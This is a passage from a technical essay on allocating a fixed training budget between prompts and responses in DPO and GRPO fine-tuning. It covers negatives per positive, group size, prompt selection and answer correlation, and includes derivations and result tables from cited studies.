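| 4 | 12 | 1.25 s² | 6.3 | 0.104 s² |
| 14 | 4 | 1.07 s² | 16.1 | 0.268 s² |

One negative is best. Four negatives make each prompt's gradient 37.5% less noisy but leave the batch 56% noisier, because the number of prompts drops from 30 to 12. (This derivation is original, as are the others below that carry no source's name.)

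With P positives and K negatives, the last factor becomes (P+K)²/(PK), which is 4 whenever P equals K. A group of eight positives and eight negatives is therefore exactly as good as eight single pairs from eight prompts, and only groups with unequal numbers of positives and negatives use the budget less efficiently.

### When a positive costs more than a negative

A human expert may write the positive while a model generates the negatives for almost nothing. Let p be the cost of a prompt together with its positive, and q the cost of each negative. Variance times cost is then proportional to

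$$(p+qK)\left(1+\frac1K\right)=p+q+qK+\frac pK$$

which is smallest at $K=\sqrt{p/q}$. If a positive costs 16 times as much as a negative, the best K is 4. The choice doesn't have to be exact. At that cost ratio, the expression equals 34q with one negative, 27q with two, 25q with four, 27q with eight and 34q again with sixteen. Going from K negatives to K + 1 pays off only if p/q exceeds K(K+1), so a second negative requires a positive more than twice as expensive, and a third requires one more than six times as expensive.

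In reality prompts differ in their average gradients. Let t² be the variance between prompts and v the variance of one response's score gradient within a prompt, which was $s^2$ above. Each prompt then contributes a variance of t² + v(1 + 1/K), and the best number of negatives becomes

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{v\,p}{(t^2+v)\,q}}$$

With p = 16q and t² = 3v, the best K falls from four to two. If p = q, the formula gives a number below one, so a single negative remains best.

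When responses to the same prompt are correlated, adding negatives can be a better use of the budget than adding prompts. In the earlier case where each negative is an edited copy of the positive, variance times cost is 1.20 s² with one negative and 1.04 s² with two or three, if a prompt costs the same as a negative. This advantage disappears once the variance between prompts, t², exceeds about 0.17 s². Nobody appears to have measured t² for a DPO gradient, so it's hard to say how often correlation makes adding negatives the better choice.

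These formulas leave out memory limits. They also assume an endless supply of fresh prompts, whereas most training runs go through the same prompts several times. Once a developer runs out of new prompts, adding another negative is better than adding no data, because it still reduces noise. The formulas also assume that every prompt has both a positive and a negative. This is often false in reinforcement learning, where the model may get a hard problem wrong every time.

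### Batch size or negatives under a memory limit

Sabitov, Volkov and Zaytsev (2026), in *Batch Size or Negatives?*, examined this choice for conventional recommenders, which score items directly instead of writing their titles. Memory limits the product of n, the number of training examples in a batch, and K, the number of items scored as negatives. Calling that product B, they bound the gradient variance of the last layer by an expression of the form

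$$\frac an+\frac b{BK}$$

where a and b don't depend on how the memory is divided. Replacing n with B/K and minimising gives $K=\sqrt{b/a}$, another square root of a ratio. This K stays the same however large the memory is, so any extra memory should go to more examples. In practice, all examples in a batch share one set of items, which has to include everyone's positive. K therefore can't be much smaller than n, and the best permitted split is n = K = √B.

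The test used SASRec, a widely used recommender that predicts a user's next item. All three splits use the same memory. The table shows NDCG@10 scores with the Adam optimiser, averaged over five seeds. NDCG@10 rewards placing the right item near the top of a list of ten.

| Dataset | 32 examples, 512 items | 64 examples, 256 items | 128 examples, 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.0361 | 0.0373 | 0.0359 |
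| Gowalla | 0.0649 | 0.0858 | 0.0889 |
| Netflix | 0.0378 | 0.0377 | 0.0388 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.0189 | 0.0197 | 0.0201 |

The even split did best on three of the four datasets, but only the Gowalla gap is large compared with the spread between seeds. With plain gradient descent, the even split was never best. On MovieLens-20M it scored 0.0093, compared with 0.0176 for the smallest batch. A likely reason is that every split in the plain gradient descent runs used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so the largest batch took a quarter as many steps of roughly the same size.

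Sabitov and colleagues also report that larger batches converge faster, but they measure this by adding up the validation loss over all training steps, and larger batches take fewer steps. On MovieLens-20M with Adam, the total nearly halved each time the batch doubled, from 414 to 219 to 112. Having fewer steps would produce almost the same totals even if the loss curve stayed at the same height. The final scores are better evidence, but they support the rule only weakly. All the settings compared also use hundreds of negatives, so the results don't test one negative against four.

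### Two answers per prompt against sixteen

GRPO offers a larger test of this trade-off. It compares each answer with the average reward of its group of G answers, and many developers use large groups because they expect a more accurate average to give better updates.

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO doesn't need an accurate average. Its variant, 2-GRPO, reduces the group to two answers. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one gets a weight of +1 and the wrong one −1, much like a DPO pair that the model generates during training. If both are right or both are wrong, there is no update.

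They argue that many noisy updates average out. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time. In a pair, a right answer has a wrong partner 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8, and a wrong answer's average weight is −0.2. In a very large group, the weights would be 2 and −0.5. The ratio is the same, so for this problem the average updates from pairs and large groups point in the same direction and differ only in size, by a factor of 2.5.

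That factor is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. Pairs therefore give less relative weight than large groups do to very hard and very easy problems. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question whether this helps or hurts.

Their other argument is weaker. They expect the score gradients of right and wrong answers to be correlated, because the same model answers the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other would cancel noise. But GRPO subtracts the full negative gradient, and with equal variances the difference is less noisy than the positive gradient alone only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. They don't measure the correlation, and as explained earlier, independent sampling leaves none for a fixed prompt.

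They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for ten epochs on about 7,500 mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy across five benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each question.

| Model and training set | Untrained | 2 answers | 16 answers | Hours, 2 answers | Hours, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
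| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that training with pairs achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of sixteen, while using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes what the models could do before training; pairs achieved about 94% of the average accuracy gain from training itself. Groups of sixteen used fourteen more answers at every visit to a prompt, or over a million more in total, and raised accuracy by an average of only one percentage point over pairs.

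The runs had equal numbers of prompt visits, but groups of two used 150,000 answers and groups of sixteen used 1.2 million. The results show that large groups are a poor use of extra answers, but not how much another use of those answers would have helped. A longer run on MATH comes closer to an equal-budget comparison. In that run, a version of 2-GRPO that replaced uninformative pairs with new ones reached higher validation scores than groups of sixteen in less time. This was a single comparison on one dataset.

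The runs being compared used different learning rates, which complicates the main result. Every update used 512 answers, either two for each of 256 prompts or sixteen for each of 32. The runs with two answers per prompt therefore made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate for those runs eightfold to compensate. They report no search for the best rate in either setting.

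Pairs also seem to do worse on hard questions. On AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 questions, pairs were behind in four of the five comparisons on the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts. The largest gap was 9.6 points, or about three questions, for the DeepSeek model.

### Why a random pair wastes answers

A DPO pair always contains a better and a worse response, but a GRPO pair often doesn't, which changes the budget calculation. Even when the model solves the problem half the time, two random answers are both right or both wrong in half of all cases.

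Take GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and suppose that the noise in the score gradients is much larger than the average difference between right and wrong answers. If we rescale the update so that its average is the same for every group size, its variance for one prompt is w/(G − 1), where w is a constant for the prompt. With B answers spread over B/G prompts, the variance of the batch average is

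$$\frac1B\left(G\,t^2+\frac{G}{G-1}\,w\right)$$

where t² is again the variance between prompts. If t² is zero, only the factor G/(G − 1) matters. It is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for groups of four, 1.14 for eight and 1.07 for sixteen, so larger groups can nearly halve the noise at the same cost. Variance between prompts favours smaller groups, and the best size is $G=1+\sqrt{w/t^2}$. That is two if w = t², four if w = 9t² and sixteen if w = 225t². The advice to use one negative per positive in DPO therefore doesn't mean that GRPO should use pairs.

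In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran the comparison needed for this calculation, training Qwen3-1.7B on a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems for 250 updates and dividing a fixed number of answers per update in different ways. Each setting had a separately tuned learning rate and two seeds. The table shows the results for 128 answers per update. A group is silent if all its answers earn the same reward. The untrained model scored 37.5.

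| Prompts × answers | G/(G − 1) | Silent groups, random prompts | Accuracy, random prompts | Accuracy, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 1.33 | 62% | 40.9 | 42.9 |
| 16 × 8 | 1.14 | 48% | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| 8 × 16 | 1.07 | 37% | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| 4 × 32 | 1.03 | 31% | 41.6 | 42.5 |

With random prompts, fewer prompts and more answers per prompt worked best. Most of the gain came between four and eight answers per prompt, where the predicted factor also changes most. The differences are small, though. With four answers per prompt, a setting with only four prompts scored 41.0, higher than one with 32, so chance can probably move these scores by half a point or more. None of the settings used pairs.

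For the last column, Koyluoglu chose prompts whose answers were likely to earn mixed rewards. The method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, it keeps an uncertain estimate of how much the rewards vary in each bin. To pick a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and uses the bin with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, occasionally returns to bins that have stopped being useful.

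Once the method chose the prompts, the best setting switched to 32 prompts with four answers each. Koyluoglu suggests that well-chosen prompts don't need many answers to produce a mixed group. This is plausible, but the share of silent groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy across the ten settings. The variation in difficulty within an update did predict the gain, but increasing that variation directly improved accuracy by much less than expected. The cause of the switch is therefore unclear.

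Choosing better prompts added 2.1 points at 32 × 4, while the best way of dividing the answers among random prompts added only 0.7. The learning rate mattered even more. With four prompts and four answers each, doubling the rate from its best value lowered accuracy from 41.0 to 36.9. If the learning rate isn't tuned for each group size, the error in a comparison such as the one between two and sixteen answers could easily be larger than the reported difference.

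Other experiments disagree about the best group size. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the training objective fluctuated more with groups of two answers than with groups of four or eight. In classical control tasks without language models, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight generally beat groups of 16 to 128. Smaller groups allow more updates from the same amount of experience, but the advantage largely remained when groups were compared at the same number of updates.

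*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives one way to reconcile such results. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models with 4 to 32 answers per prompt, the largest groups of answers reached the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct prompts. When computation was fixed instead, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. A developer with few prompts and plenty of computation should therefore use larger groups than one with many prompts and little computation.

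### Hard prompts and scarce prompts

The case for more answers per prompt is strongest when the model rarely solves the problem. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance of being all wrong, compared with 19% for a group of 32. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) and *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) both argue against giving every problem the same number of answers, since easy problems then get more than they need and hard ones may get no correct answer.

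Wu and colleagues reply that the total number of attempts is what counts. Eight visits to a prompt with two answers each have the same chance of finding a right answer as one visit with sixteen, and a better chance if the model improves between visits. This is correct, but on hard problems a right answer found in a pair has less influence than one found in a larger group, as the weights above show.

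A formula from Bay and Yearick shows how large that difference can be. If the model solves a problem with probability π, a group needs roughly

$$G\approx\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

answers for the average update to come within a fraction ε of its size in a very large group. For a shortfall of 5%, that is 10 answers at a success rate of 50% and 53 at a success rate of 5%. The formula concerns the size of the update, not its noise. A developer could also enlarge the updates from hard problems by reweighting them, without generating more answers.

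Hard problems also provide less information per answer. Under the assumptions of the budget calculation, the squared signal per answer, relative to the noise, is proportional to π(1 − π). This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%, so each answer to the harder problem provides about a fifth as much. Hard problems can still be worth sampling if the model has little left to learn from the easier ones. If the model never succeeds on a problem, sampling a larger group of answers doesn't help.

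The number of prompts can limit training more than the number of responses per prompt. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, even though training used each prompt about 80 times and sampled eight answers each time. It did learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They attribute the initial failure to the model soon giving equally good answers to most of the 30 prompts, which left only a few to drive the updates. More answers to the same prompts could have produced some extra contrast, but adding new prompts is a more direct remedy. The two runs didn't have matched budgets, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is.

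### One answer per prompt

For some purposes, one answer per prompt is better than two. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tune adapters with only a few trainable parameters, using a gradient-free search that scores each candidate by the share of 256 problems it solves, with one answer to each. They argue that this is the most informative way to use a fixed number of answers, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

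The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how strongly answers to the same problem resemble each other. G answers to one problem estimate the average success rate as precisely as G/(1 + (G − 1)ρ) answers to different problems. The same formula applies to correlated negatives.

The silent groups in Koyluoglu's experiments give a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 39% to match the training prompts. If ρ is 0.56, then 62%, 48%, 38% and 30% of groups should be silent with 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers, which is very close to the measured 62%, 48%, 37% and 31%. At that correlation, four answers to one problem are worth only 1.5 answers to different problems.

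With four or fewer trainable numbers, Kulkarni and colleagues' search mostly matched or beat GRPO, which used four answers per prompt and about the same total number of answers. The two methods also update the model differently, so we can't tell from this result which allocation is better. Correlation between answers to the same prompt is less harmful in GRPO because it subtracts the group's average reward, which removes much of the effect of a problem being easy or hard. This subtraction requires at least two answers per prompt.

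### The claim for several responses per prompt

Gupta and colleagues claim the opposite for their set-level loss, MPO. They say that, with a constant budget, several responses per prompt work better than more prompts with fewer responses each. This contradicts the budget formula less than it may seem to, because their larger groups add positives as well as negatives, and balanced groups are as efficient as single pairs if prompts have similar average gradients. The cost of writing or collecting prompts could then favour larger groups. Selecting responses could also favour them, since a larger pool contains clearer examples of good and bad answers.

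Their bias theorem is weaker support, because the errors it describes also average out across prompts. If the positives are independent and have the same variance within each prompt, one positive for each of four prompts reduces the error exactly as much as four positives for a single prompt.
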